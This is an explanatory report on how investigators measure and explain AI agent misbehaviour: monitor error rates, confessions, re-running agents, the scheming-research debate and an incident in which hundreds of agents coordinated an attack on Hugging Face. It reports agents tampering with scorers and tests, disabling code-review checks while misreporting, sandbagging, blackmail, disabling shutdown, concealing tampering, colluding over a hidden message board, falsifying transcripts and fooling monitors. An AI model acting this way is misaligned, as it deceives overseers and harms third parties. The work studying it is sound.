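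When a monitor is trained on labelled examples, high scores on familiar datasets can hide weaker performance on new ones. A small Qwen model trained on all six datasets reached an AUC of 0.997 on new examples from the same datasets. When the researchers left out one dataset at a time and tested the model on it, the average AUC was 0.895. On one held-out dataset, training lowered the AUC from 0.869 to 0.729. The model had evidently learned features of the other datasets that didn't indicate cheating in this one.

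Evaluators sometimes validate a monitor on very few cases. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Meta-Agent Challenge* that their auditing agent agreed with a human annotator on all eight test runs. If the agent's true rate of disagreement with the annotator were about 31%, it would still agree on eight runs in a row 5% of the time. Seven of the eight runs broke the rules, so only one could have led to a false accusation.

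The best evidence of how well a monitor works in a particular setting comes from runs in that setting. An evaluator can take a random sample of recent runs, have people label them without seeing the monitor's verdicts, and compare the labels with the verdicts. If tampering is rare, the sample will measure the false-positive rate well but contain too few cases to measure the detection rate. The evaluator can then add tampered runs, though these may again be unrealistic.

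### Measured rates and what they count

In July 2026, AISI published the share of runs in its hacking exercises in which each of five models tried to cheat. All five did so in some runs, and more capable models were not consistently more or less likely to cheat. AISI took this to mean that cheating depends on training methods, including training meant to make a model behave well, as well as on capability.

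AISI describes its rates as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some cases. That is true only if the monitor misses more cases than it wrongly flags. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, but even a few can distort a low rate. If q is the share of runs that a monitor flags, d its detection rate and f its false-positive rate, then the share of runs with tampering is

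b = (q − f) / (d − f).

The monitor in the earlier example flagged 5.8% of runs. With a detection rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the formula gives (0.058 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 1%, so the raw figure was almost six times the corrected one.

The correction is also very sensitive to the false-positive rate. An evaluator who measured that rate as 5% on 1,000 clean runs could easily be off by a percentage point. If the true rate is 4%, tampering occurred in about 2.2% of runs. If it is 6%, the monitor's errors alone could account for all the flags. Having people check every flag avoids this calculation, and the confirmed cases give a lower bound on the amount of tampering, as long as the people judge them correctly.

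Other published rates measure different things. The METR figure is from URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's report is a pilot study of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The CAISI figures cover one attempt at each task. The last two rows cover the sessions that the study of real coding work took from SWE-chat, a public dataset.

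| Behaviour | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini passes with code that fits only the tests (CAISI) | 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 1.0% |
| o3 passes after reading a newer version of the software (CAISI) | 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 0.4% |
| Agents cheat (METR) | Successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more | At least 16% |
| Agents seriously weaken a check on their work without permission | Real coding sessions | 1.9% |
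| Agents seriously overstate their success | Real coding sessions | 1.8% |

METR counts cheating as a share of successful runs only, so the eightfold gap between its figure and the one for real coding sessions does not show that agents cheat eight times as often in METR's data. Suppose an agent completes 10% of very long tasks honestly and another 2% by cheating. Cheating then accounts for 2 in 12 successes, or 17%, but only 2% of all runs. As tasks get harder and honest success becomes rarer, the share of successes that involve cheating can rise even if the agent cheats no more often.

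CAISI counts only cheating that produced a pass, while AISI counts attempts to cheat. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model it tested tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts. Counting those guesses would greatly raise CAISI's cheating rate for the same behavior.

The coding study counts only severe cases, meaning those in which an agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. The results also depend on which sessions gave agents an opportunity, and many sessions required no review that an agent could evade. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit rules about review. Without that user, the rate would be close to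 half as high.

The same study shows why models are hard to compare. People had used different models for different work, so a model with a high rate may have received more tasks with checks to evade. For a fair comparison, every model would need the same tasks and instructions, and the same monitor would need to read all the transcripts. Even then, the monitor could be better at catching one model than another. In Terminal Wrench, a GPT-5.4 monitor that saw only commands and outputs had an AUC of 0.95 on GPT-5.4's hacks but 0.88 on Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

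### Confessions and written reasoning as evidence of intent

Even when a monitor correctly identifies tampering, that doesn't show the agent knew it was breaking a rule. Asking the agent can help, but the models that AISI questioned did not consistently acknowledge their cheating, let alone call it wrong. If an agent admits the action but says it was permitted, that confirms the action but doesn't settle whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

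A model's admission of tampering can be much stronger evidence than its denial. Suppose a model admits to breaking the rules after 40% of the runs in which it tampered and after 1% of clean runs. The likelihood ratio for tampering is then 40 for an admission and 0.60 / 0.99, or about 0.6, for a denial. If a monitor's flag has put the probability of tampering at 15%, an independent admission raises it to about 88%, but a denial lowers it only to about 10%.

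An agent's confession is good evidence of tampering only if false confessions are rare. Models can be too willing to agree with a suggestion, so asking "Why did you cheat?" may produce admissions from agents that did nothing wrong. An investigator can measure how often this happens by asking the same question after runs that people have confirmed as clean. A neutral request, such as asking the agent to explain how it got its result, is less likely to suggest an answer. If the logs can confirm the details of an admission, the investigator doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

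Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence of what it understood at the time, but it is often missing. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 varies how much reasoning it writes at each step, and it rarely wrote any for the action AISI classified as cheating. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. When a transcript contains no reasoning about a rule, the agent may have overlooked the rule, or considered it without writing anything the investigator can see.

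Another study seems to conflict with this result. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. The two results may be compatible, partly because they cover different models and tasks, and partly because a rationale isn't an admission. Thaman interprets the finding as showing that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. An agent that writes "I'll use the stored answers because this is faster" has explained its action without showing that it knows a rule forbids it.

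The most incriminating transcripts show the agent considering whether an action would be cheating and then taking it, as AISI observed in some runs. This comes close to the definition of a deliberate act, because the agent described the action as out of bounds before taking it. Such a passage is also more credible than Claude's remarks that the internet was a simulation, because writing that its next step breaks the rules gives an agent no excuse.

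An investigator still needs the complete transcript, including the instructions. METR told Claude to sabotage its tasks, and Claude said so in its original reasoning. METR then openly changed a few words of that reasoning to build the MALT dataset, and anyone who read only the edited version would conclude that Claude wanted to sabotage the tasks. A judgement about motive can therefore depend heavily on a short passage, even when nobody has tried to falsify the record.

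An agent's actions can sometimes show what it knew, even without any written reasoning. In one of the real coding sessions, a software project required another person's approval before anyone could add code to its main version. The agent told the user only that the automatic checks had passed and that it was merging the code. It then switched off the approval requirement and one other check, added its code and immediately switched both back on. The agent must have known about the requirement, because it disabled exactly the checks that were blocking the merge.

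That sequence doesn't quite prove that the agent thought it was doing something forbidden. It might have believed that the user's request gave it permission, and restored the settings to leave the project tidy. Its failure to mention the change makes that less plausible, because an agent that thought it had permission would have had little reason to leave it out. The agent could still have been careless about reporting. To test that explanation, an investigator could check whether it usually mentions changes of that size, or re-run the session.

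Transcripts may become less useful as evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind that assessment, found that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. Detection rates measured on older models, including those in MALT, may therefore be too high for current ones. An evaluator who relies on a monitor needs to measure its detection rate again whenever the agent changes, even if the monitor stays the same.

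## Re-running the agent to find out why it acted

An investigator can put an AI agent back into almost exactly the same situation to see whether it would act differently under another instruction, which nobody can do with a nurse or a futures trader. If someone saved the agent's transcript and files, the investigator can restore them, change one feature of the situation and let the model continue, as many times as necessary.

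The coding agent that switched off an approval requirement, merged its code and switched the requirement back on may have believed that the user's request gave it permission. An investigator could restore the session to just before that step and add a line saying that only a reviewer can waive approval. If the agent bypasses the requirement as often as it does without the line, that explanation becomes much less plausible. If it stops, the result is consistent with an honest misunderstanding, but also with an agent that takes liberties until someone explicitly forbids them.

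### What the investigator has to save

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full message history and a snapshot of the file system as the minimum needed to re-run the agent. These may not be enough if the agent used live websites or other outside services, which will have changed since. A language model can stand in for those services by inventing plausible replies, but the agent may react differently to them than to real ones.

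Re-running the agent in a perfect copy of the situation still won't reproduce the run, because the model picks its words partly at random. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites an analysis of an autonomous agent in which this randomness was identified as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what happened. The randomness matters less for finding out why the agent acted, since the investigator can run the agent many times with and without a change to the situation and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

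The investigator also has to re-run the unedited version, because the original run may have been unusual. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, an internal research model was attacking outside systems when it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restored the transcript to that point and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs, so the original run alone would have made the model seem more restrained than it was.

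If every stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### From written reasoning to a prediction

*Model Incrimination* tried a two-step method on six tasks in which models did something troubling. Investigators first read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then test those explanations by changing the prompt or the environment. The chain of thought can be useful here even if it is unreliable, because investigators use it only to find explanations worth testing.

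Nobody can observe a motive, but a motive should make the agent behave differently in some situations than a mistake would, and the tests look for those differences. The researchers have no known correct answer for why a model acted, so they look for agreement between experiments that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

In one of the six cases, Kimi K2 Thinking had to set up a type checker, a program that looks for code using the wrong kind of data, to run before every commit (a saved change to the project). Kimi then had to commit a small file, but the project already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or break its instructions to get the file past the checker. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

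Kimi often wrote in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes that its own approach was "more proper than the user's". The researchers therefore tested whether Kimi was avoiding effort or had misunderstood what the user wanted.

If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should use fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly. This supports laziness as the explanation but doesn't rule out a misunderstanding, because a model that sees a huge number of old errors might sincerely conclude that the user can't have meant it to fix them all.

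The researchers then described the situation to Kimi in the third person and asked what the agent should do. If the instructions had misled Kimi, it should sometimes have answered that the agent should leave the errors alone, but it never did. So Kimi could understand the instructions, though it might have read them differently during the task. In a different experiment, Kimi could cheat by reading a file that contained a secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked about it as its own act, but never when shown the same run as someone else's.

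The researchers concluded that Kimi had a real tendency to avoid effort. They still had to find out whether it knew that the user would disapprove, because under their definitions that knowledge separates misalignment from a mistake.

### Why finding no cover-up proves little

An agent that knows it has broken a rule may try to hide it. To test for this, the researchers let Kimi choose between a broad review of its work, which would expose a workaround, and a narrow one, which would not. If Kimi was hiding something, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after a workaround than after honest work, but it did not.

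*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives several reasons to doubt this apparent innocence. Kimi may have suspected a test, or failed to see that the narrow review would protect it. It may also have been willing to break the instruction but not to hide that it had, just as many people who leave work early would not lie about it.

The test also needs many runs, because only those with a workaround can show a cover-up. If 13% of runs contain a workaround, 110 runs would give an investigator about 14 workarounds. Suppose the agent chooses the narrow review after 20% of honest runs. With 14 workarounds, the investigator would have an 80% chance of noticing a difference only if the agent chose the narrow review after nearly 60% of them. The investigator would usually miss a rise to 35%.

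An investigator can make a negative result more informative by giving the same test to a model that has something to hide. If a model with secret instructions to conceal its workarounds chooses the narrow review and Kimi does not, the test can evidently detect at least one kind of concealment.

### How many re-runs are enough

Small numbers of re-runs can mislead in either direction when the behaviour is rare. To compare two versions of a task in which the agent misbehaves at rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of runs needed for each version is

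n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so an edit that does nothing will seem to have an effect in 5% of experiments. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose an edit cuts Kimi's workaround rate from 13% to 3%. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.1422 / 0.01, or about 110 runs of each version. If the edit cuts the rate only to 10%, the investigator needs about 1,770 runs of each. A fall from 86% to 18% would show up in about ten.

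Investigators usually try several edits, and repeated testing again makes a false positive more likely. With ten edits, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.5%. At that threshold, distinguishing a rate of 13% from one of 3% takes about 190 runs per version.

Re-runs from one saved state all share the same history, so even a thousand of them reveal little about how the agent behaves in other situations, though they measure very precisely what it does from that state. To support a general claim about the agent, the investigator should spread the runs over many starting points and tasks.

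### Alarming behaviour with an ordinary cause

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated behaviour that looked like self-preservation in some models. While solving maths problems, the models had disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, although their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or obey the shutdown instruction. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the behaviour disappeared when the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction came first. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) more cautiously attribute much of the behaviour to unclear instructions and incentives to complete the task.

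A self-preserving model might also obey once an instruction became explicit. But the simpler explanation now accounts for the result, so the original experiment no longer provides much evidence of self-preservation.

Blackmail is a less clear case. In a test built by Anthropic researchers, a model reads company emails and learns that the person planning to shut it down is having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86% of runs. Hopman and colleagues removed a line telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals", and the rate fell to 18%.

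The line clearly caused most of the blackmail, but that doesn't show the motive was benign. A prompt that draws attention to a threat could bring out a tendency the model already has, and 18% is still a high rate of blackmail. Macar and colleagues provide better evidence against self-preservation as the motive. They found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour on the original blackmail tests.

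DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading a warning in the test's documentation that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would lose its knowledge of arithmetic. R1 had often taken the warning as an instruction to underperform, although its behavior looked like self-protection. During training, surprising details in a model's files usually matter to the task, so a model may learn to treat them as hints.

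One edit distinguished between the two explanations. It kept the warning but added a change history in which the developers said they were removing the passage because models should not see it during a test. The policy still applied, so a model that feared the consequences had as much reason as before to do badly. But the model could no longer take the warning as a hint, and the underperformance almost disappeared.

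Stopping there can mislead researchers, as it did with OpenAI's o3. The edits that worked on R1 also worked on o3, which suggested that o3 had been confused too. But other researchers had already tested o3 in a similar setting while varying what would happen after a high score. It underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities, but not in control versions where the consequence affected neither. This held for several prompts that did not mention deployment. Confusion does not easily explain why only those consequences mattered, and the researchers who had made the edits accepted that they had overstated their conclusion about o3.

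For almost any misbehaviour, deliberate or not, an investigator who looks long enough will probably find an edit that stops it. Such an edit supports a benign explanation only if it removes the supposed confusion and leaves the temptation in place. The investigator should also test the reverse, removing the temptation and leaving the confusing text in place.

### Behaviour that stayed suspicious

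Re-runs can also strengthen a case against a model. *Model Incrimination* concluded that frontier models hack rewards strategically but weaker ones do not. Two agents can therefore exploit the same flaw in a scorer for different reasons, so an investigator can't assume that an explanation for one model applies to another.

The same researchers found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated blatantly at puzzles, and that changing the prompt rarely stopped it. Most of the cheating vanished when they had it play against a human. Accidental cheating should be just as common against a person, so the cheating was probably a choice. It is less clear whether Gemini considered it forbidden. It might have thought that any trick was fair in a puzzle without an opponent.

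Anthropic's re-runs of the Claude Mythos 5 incident are the most detailed example of tests contradicting a model's excuse. The model had uploaded a malicious package to a public repository while claiming that the internet was simulated. If it did this only because it believed that claim, weakening the belief should have made it do so less often.

Anthropic restored the transcript to the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, added signs that the system was real, and re-ran the model from there. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the upload stayed at about 45%. The model's conduct therefore did not depend much on its stated belief.

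When the output was edited to include an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model had gone ahead despite strong evidence that the host was live and was deterred only by certainty, which fits recklessness better than a wish to do harm.

The model also seems to have acted partly out of habit. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. The re-runs began with a transcript full of the model's own harmful actions, so the results may partly reflect a tendency to continue whatever is already under way.

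The same method produced milder findings about Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company it believed was a permitted target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it significantly less likely to proceed. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending the exercise without penalty, the model abandoned its task in every re-run within four turns of losing its original target. Both models still behaved badly, but they responded to information that should have mattered.

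### How an edit can mislead

Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz ran an experiment that shows how to check what an edit is testing. They gave DeepSeek R1 a simple maths evaluation and asked it to report anything suspicious. R1 found a note in its files from an earlier copy of itself that had made the questions too easy, so that nobody could accurately assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, the rate fell to 7.4%.

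R1 might have left out the note because the question did not seem to cover it. To test this, Singh and Kroiz had the earlier copy tamper with the evaluation for fun, which gave R1 little reason to protect that copy. R1 failed to report the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs. R1 might also have found a note from itself more believable, but it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%).

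That left R1's loyalty to its earlier decision as the most likely explanation, which its reasoning also suggested. When Singh and Kroiz repeatedly regenerated sentences about the earlier copy's identity to remove them, concealment fell to 33.0%. Those sentences therefore contributed to the concealment, but something else accounted for much of it.

One cause can also mask another. In another experiment, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company and discovered that the company's main client used the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed this in 65% of runs. The table shows the results of various edits. The last column gives the odds ratio, the odds of the behaviour before the edit divided by the odds afterwards.

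| Edit | Before | After | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the ethically troubling content | 65% | 35% | 3.4 |
| Move the company from Myanmar to Sweden | 65% | 59% | 1.3 |
| Move it to Sweden after removing several other reasons to disclose | 19% | 3% | 7.6 |

Kimi had several reasons to speak up, each sufficient on its own. Removing only the country left the others in place, so the country seemed hardly to matter. An investigator who tests one explanation at a time may wrongly dismiss all of them.

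The odds ratios also make small rates easier to compare. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) recommends them because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

They also warn against what they call circular analysis. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 wordings of a scenario in which somebody threatens to replace the agent, with 20 runs of each, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 5% for every wording. There is a 55% chance that at least one wording will produce four or more cases, an apparent rate of at least 20%. If the evaluator picks that wording, removes the threat and runs the scenario again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%. The threat will seem to have caused the misbehaviour, though it had no effect. Fresh runs of the chosen wording with the threat still in place would expose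 the error.

Even the way an investigator counts misbehaviour can create a false difference between versions. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model answers with different language-model judges and different rules for borderline scores. The share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, nearly the same gap as the one that took 110 runs per version to detect. An investigator should therefore use the same judge and threshold for both versions, and check by hand that the edit hasn't changed what the judge reacts to.

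### The dispute over scheming research

In July 2025, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of research on scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't share. They compared this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and AI researchers risked repeating these mistakes. They also complained that many scheming studies "lack hypotheses and control conditions".

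Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* includes responses from researchers whose work the critique discussed. Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, had told Transformer before the critique appeared that he set out to build a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". His team closed off the model's other options one by one, but the model could always have accepted being replaced. His co-author Evan Hubinger said they had made it very clear that this was a stress test and not normal use. Ryan Greenblatt objected to being grouped with weaker work, since the critique itself credited his study of models resisting retraining with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann thought the criticisms applied to less of the research than a quick reading suggests, and that a fast-moving field needs quick exploratory work as well as rigorous experiments.

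Summerfield and colleagues had acknowledged that not all their criticisms applied to every paper. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a demonstration is for. One transcript is enough to show that a model can blackmail someone, but showing that it did so to preserve itself requires a control scenario without the threat to the model. Similarly, a transcript can prove that an agent rewrote its scorer, but showing why requires a comparison.

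Järviniemi and colleagues, also from the institute, later ran a much larger experiment of the kind recommended in the critique. They collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 settings, and varied 12 features independently. Six were strategic, such as whether somebody was threatening to replace the model or whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions to act independently. The two groups explained the misbehaviour about equally well, and strategic features did not matter more for more capable models.

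The equal split suggests that troubling behaviour can come from either scheming or confusion. But sorting the cases into two groups was partly a judgement call, and the tests looked at acts such as hiding messages, so the split may not hold for tampering with a scorer. An investigator should still test both kinds of cause.

### Whether there is a stable motive to find

A model may not have one motive that explains a whole run. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that a model holds a belief at one word but not at another, or that one part of the network drives an action while another part represents it as bad. The question of what such a model "really" wanted may have no answer.

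The researchers respond by treating a motive as a simple factor that helps to predict what the model does across many situations. On this view, R1's loyalty to its earlier copy counts as a motive partly because it reappeared when the earlier copy had tampered for other reasons, such as concern about surveillance. An explanation that predicts the agent's behaviour only in the situation that suggested it is probably just a description of the incident.

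The agent may also recognise that a re-run is a test. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulated workplace for coding agents. When AISI ran ordinary tasks from its own staff in the simulation, three Claude models could not reliably distinguish the results from real use. But when asked, they could still reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary work by the tasks themselves.

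Re-runs of a real incident are less likely to make the agent suspect a test, because somebody really assigned the task. Edits made for the re-run are more likely to look artificial. Singh and Kroiz found that Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it wrote that it might be in a test. This is mildly reassuring, but the model could also have suspected a test in the runs where it didn't write that.

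The problem is even harder to avoid for the Claude incidents. In a related hacking exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also ran the newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, where they did harm only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so those re-runs can't show what they would do if they were wrong.

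### What it would take to show intention

Gupta and colleagues give intention as a prime example of a concept that researchers use without an agreed definition. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal one in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). In simplified form, an agent that chose action a over an alternative b intended outcome X if

E[U | b, with X guaranteed] ≥ E[U | a],

where E[U] is how well the agent expects to do by its own goals. In other words, the agent intended the outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer that action had the outcome been certain anyway.

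Suppose an agent values a pass at 10 and the effort of editing the scorer at −1. Editing guarantees a pass, so it is worth 9, while honest work passes 40% of the time and is worth 4. The agent therefore edits the scorer. If a pass were certain either way, the agent would leave the scorer alone, because that would be worth 10 instead of 9. So the agent edited the scorer in order to pass.

Suppose the edit also breaks a colleague's script, and the agent doesn't care whether the script works. If the script were certain to break anyway, editing would still be worth 9 to the agent and honest work 4. The agent would still edit, so breaking the script was an unintended side effect.

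To apply this definition, an investigator has to know which alternatives the agent had and what it expected each to achieve. An obvious test is to re-run the task, guarantee the agent a pass, and see whether the edits stop. The test works only if the agent believes the guarantee, which may look like a trick. The agent might also stop trying altogether, so the investigator should check that it still does the rest of the work.

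Even a clear result would not establish deliberate tampering. Honest agents also intend to pass, and an agent can edit a scorer to get a pass without realising that the task forbids it. The investigator needs a second comparison, in which one version of the instructions permits the edit and the other forbids it. If the agent edits the scorer in both versions but reports the edit only when it is permitted, the difference is hard to explain unless the agent has registered the rule.

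## Investigating an incident when the records may be false

A re-run starts from a saved transcript, so its result is only as reliable as that transcript. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI attacked another company, and some falsified parts of their own transcripts. Investigators then had to work out what the agents had done, and why, from records the agents had tried to change.

### The attack on Hugging Face

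Starting on July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program using one specified vulnerability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

The agents could install software from a shared server, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages there. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and believed that the scorer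 would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. They spent most of the next few days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI had never set it up, so the agents could have submitted the flags without fooling anything.

About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on its servers, took credentials and copied private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents had done it, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21.

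### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chain of thought, and they spoke to nine of its researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for any further data. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

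OpenAI set the review period, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These covered what the agents did, how they cooperated, what they were thinking and whether they hid their actions. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or the agents' breach of more of OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

The investigators couldn't re-run the agents either. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but nobody could then test an explanation by changing the agents' instructions and seeing whether their behavior changed. The findings about motive are based on what the agents wrote and did at the time.

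### Finding out what was missing

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much these left out, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

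In response, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. With one failure in 100, the true share of messages from missing agents could still be as high as about 5%. Many transcripts also lacked short stretches of activity, so Wijk and colleagues estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

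The larger collection changed their conclusions. They learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

Tracing messages to transcripts can't reveal an agent that joined the attack without posting on the board. The test also doesn't cover the days before July 7. Agents had broken into the same shared server in June and used an earlier message board there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs like these that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI replaced the server on July 6 and says it preserved the old one's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement. For the rest of that earlier period,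 they had only OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

### Analysis by one of the models under investigation

Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the other model in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents.

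These analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a lot of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies, but they could not rule out that the model had misled them to protect other agents.

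The sorting of messages by topic was also unreliable. The investigators used a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which confused attempts to falsify transcripts with attempts to trick the scorer so often that they merged the two categories. Their estimate of the share of agents interested in falsifying transcripts ranged from 20% to about 50%, depending on how strictly they defined interest and whether they included other tampering with the scorer.

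The main findings depend on different kinds of evidence, with different weaknesses:

| Finding | Main evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Count from transcripts | A model decided which agents had taken part |
| Most activity on the board had shifted to Hugging Face by the afternoon of July 11 | Count of messages by topic | GPT-5.6 Terra's topic labels were unreliable |
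| Most attackers mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Agents' reasoning | A model sorted the reasons, and the investigators had no time to check them closely |
| Agents knew the attack was out of scope | Agents' reasoning | Searches for this covered only 10 to 30 transcripts |
| Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face's own logs | Server logs don't show why |

### What the agents wanted

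*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technical timeline in which Hugging Face's engineers call the intrusion an attempt to "steal the test solutions". Their conclusion was reasonable, because the agents had opened five datasets that appeared to contain material from ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, but an agent looking for clues about the scorer would have opened the same files.

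The transcripts contained the agents' stated reasons, which the server logs lacked. By the time of the attack, the agents could already generate the flags and mainly needed the scorer to accept them as earned. An analysis agent sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

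The two motives overlap so much that the exact split between them means little. An agent might, for instance, want old records because they show how the scorer works. Some agents may also have wanted to steal answers. OpenAI's report, published on the same day as the outside investigation, describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but the investigators' account fits the order of events better because it explains why agents that already had their flags kept going.

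### Why chance and error don't explain the attack

One agent might wander onto a forbidden server by accident, but hundreds would not all turn to the same company within hours that way, especially while assigning each other parts of the job. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Nearly all of these agents ran the same model and read the same messages, so they don't count as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence. The shared messages do show how they coordinated. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer.

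Misunderstanding is also a poor explanation. The agents had instructions to use only the specified vulnerability and a warning that they would fail if they used anything else. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

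A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked machine because this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. These cases suggest that agents had enough information to see the problem, though such objections rarely changed what they did.

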